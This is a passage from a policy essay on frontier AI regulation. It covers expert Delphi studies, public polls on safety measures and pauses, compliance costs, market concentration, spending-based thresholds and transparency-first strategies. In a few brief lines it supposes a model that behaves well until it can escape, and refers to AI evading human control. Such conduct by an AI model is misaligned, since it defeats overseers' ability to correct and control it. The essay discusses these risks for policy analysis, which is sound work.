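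*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a smaller Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 categories of law and policy. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what last. They grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on.

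The two studies disagree less than it seems. Uuk's experts judged whether audits would reduce risk, while Romanosky and colleagues asked whether each category was desirable and feasible, just as a new administration was removing AI rules. Someone could believe both that audits work and that Congress will never require them. But Romanosky and colleagues asked about desirability too, so politics may not explain the whole difference. The experts' advice to look beyond the federal government has held up fairly well. Illinois passed a law requiring audits 17 months later, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

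Both studies support reporting and disclosure in some form, but they differ on whether to make them compulsory. Neither gives much reason to think that the favoured responses would be enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, ranked risks rather than responses. Its panel judged that several risks would still have at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophe after pragmatic efforts to reduce them. These estimates are guesses about unprecedented events, but they come from the same sort of experts whose rankings policymakers quote.

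### How the public answers depend on the alternative

Americans support almost every AI safety measure that pollsters describe to them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and found that 89% would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky release. People seem slightly warier of a veto than of disclosure, but they judged each measure separately, without having to choose between them.

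The disclosure question also had no "not sure" option, which pushes undecided people to pick a side. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in the same month, included one. In that poll, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Supporters made up 85% of those who took a side, close to Verasight's figures.

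Wording has a much larger effect on answers to questions about stopping AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked voters about a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by nearly four to one, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by about three to one. An earlier question, from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, named no alternative to a pause.

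| Poll | What people were asked | For a halt | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025, 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
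| Same poll | Choose between the ban and no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Same poll | Choose between the ban and mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

A politician could give opposite impressions of the same voters by quoting either the second row or the last one. The last row is probably the better guide to what they want, because a legislature can also choose to set standards. But the standards in that question had to prevent AI from evading human control, and nothing in the wording suggested that this might be difficult or expensive. Enforcing the standard would also mean a halt if nobody knows how to meet it.

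Showing people arguments seems to affect their support less than changing the alternative does. In April 2023 the pollster YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

Other polls also suggest that the public wants AI restrained but not banned. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that Uuk works for, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most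 adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

Approval modelled on medicines also polls well. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68% of voters preferred a formal review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", while 20% preferred a light touch in which companies test their own models and the government steps in mainly after problems occur. The question included a warning about red tape but did not specify how long a review might take or what would count as failing one. Proposals for licensing AI are weakest on these two points.

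Opinion on international limits is much less settled. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI rather than coordinate with other countries. A month later the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gave arguments for and against. Republicans supported the idea by 49% to 33%. They evidently prefer the phrase "shared standards" to "coordination", or perhaps the comparison with aviation persuaded them.

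Many people have no firm opinion. A week after the government forced Fable off the market, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

### Making people choose

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers ask people to choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, then work out from many choices how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran such an experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each participant made nine choices, covering AI in the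 workplace, policing and warfare.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. Both figures are closer to 50% than they would otherwise be because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but well below the 89% support that safety measures get when people don't have to give anything up.

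The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Overall, people favoured governments over firms and international over national rules, with large exceptions:

- Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
- Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were indifferent. These are the two countries whose agreement a treaty on frontier AI would need most.
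- The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and industry leadership, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. That seems fair, but the experiment didn't offer people a choice between a licence, an audit and a published report, so a legislature can't use it to choose among those tools. The preference for safety was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, so it could change after an accident or a medical breakthrough.

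### What compliance costs

Most published figures for the cost of AI rules are forecasts, and the best known concern ordinary AI systems rather than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into line with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or 5–9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, another think tank, had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's figures. They replied that the centre had taken costs meant for high-risk systems at companies with no precautions in place and applied them far too widely.

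Both forecasts came before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that those rules now impose significant costs on American firms and could weaken them against China. This is also a prediction, and it comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation.

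One actual cost comes from METR's outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach, which used $400,000 worth of AI computation, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). That would be 0.08% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that SB 53 fully covers. The figure leaves out staff time on both sides, and a full yearly audit would cover more than one incident. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating. California has since passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

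Nobody has published an estimate of what customers lost during Fable's 19-day shutdown or the shorter wait for GPT-5.6.

### Do rules favour large firms?

Fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for small firms. If compliance costs every company $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $10 million. A rule can therefore protect incumbents even if nobody designed it to.

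The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best-measured example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. Rogers' study of medical devices fits this pattern, since small firms responded most when the FDA relaxed its requirements.

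But the overall rise in market concentration after the GDPR had faded by the end of 2018, and lasted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also applies to firms of nearly every size, unlike most frontier AI laws. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A rule that applies only to the largest developers, if anything, gives their smaller rivals an advantage.

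So the claim is much stronger against a general licence for AI than against duties limited to frontier developers. Its strength also depends on who writes the rules. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the AI industry's own proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can benefit both the companies and the public. Large companies may welcome an audit requirement because they can afford it, and the audit may still find problems.

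### Regulating companies instead of models

An exemption for small firms needs a definition of "small". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply based on the company rather than the model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

They argue in part that training computation has become a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, the usual threshold. Counting operations is also getting harder. A legislature would have to decide whether failed training runs count, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer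 could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks don't come from any one model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are harmless separately, one a capable agent and the other with knowledge of pathogens. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, which can be sound one day and dangerous the next because of its own decisions, than a drug, which stays the same after it leaves the factory.

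Later events have strengthened their case. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, but any sensible spending test would cover the company. The Hugging Face breach came from how OpenAI ran a test as much as from what its model could do. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, a spending test would also cover a company that invests billions before it has anything to sell.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. A firm that spends $200 million a year could distil a stronger model or build on published weights and stay below the threshold. Research budgets change more slowly than models do, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often, but cheaper training will eventually let more firms fall below it. One remedy is to use the threshold for company-wide duties, such as security and audits, and keep a separate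 power, like the EU's, to designate particular models.

### Transparency first, or stronger rules now

State legislatures have started by requiring information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue for starting in a similar way. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably exceed its risks and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to impose good ones quickly, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that officials can update, secure channels between allied governments and staff who can test models. The public would pay most of the cost through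 taxes.

Suppose strict rules cost society 10 and prevent a loss of 100, but there is only a 20% chance that they will turn out to be needed. Imposing them now is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average. Building capacity costs 2, and lets the government impose the rules only if the danger becomes clear. If the warning comes in time with probability *w*, this second plan is worth

0.2 × *w* × (100 − 10) − 2 = 18*w* − 2.

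With these numbers, building capacity and waiting for a warning beats doing nothing if the chance of a warning, *w*, is above 11%, but it beats acting now only if *w* is above 67%. People who expect small accidents before any large one will tend to agree with Winter and Bullock, while those who fear a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape will tend not to.

Waiting also has political drawbacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. A transparency law can put such a retreat on record without preventing it. Supporters of the gradual approach would answer that this record makes a stronger law possible. California's plan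 to move from SB 53 to mandatory standards partly supports that answer, though the Hugging Face breach probably did more to make the plan possible than a year of published frameworks did.

A legislature can also use several tools at once. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for both licensing and audits by certified independent groups, backed by civil and criminal penalties. More generally, Carpenter and Ezell write that approval usually coexists with other kinds of regulation. Drug approval, for example, works alongside factory inspections, reports of side effects and lawsuits by patients.

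These tools can interfere with each other, however. Rogers attributed the fall in injuries from medical devices to the fact that FDA clearance had been shielding manufacturers from lawsuits. If Congress licensed a frontier model and the developer could use the licence as a defence in court, a weak test might replace the strong incentive that lawsuits provide. A licensing law should state whether approval limits liability, and approval probably shouldn't do so until the tests are much better.
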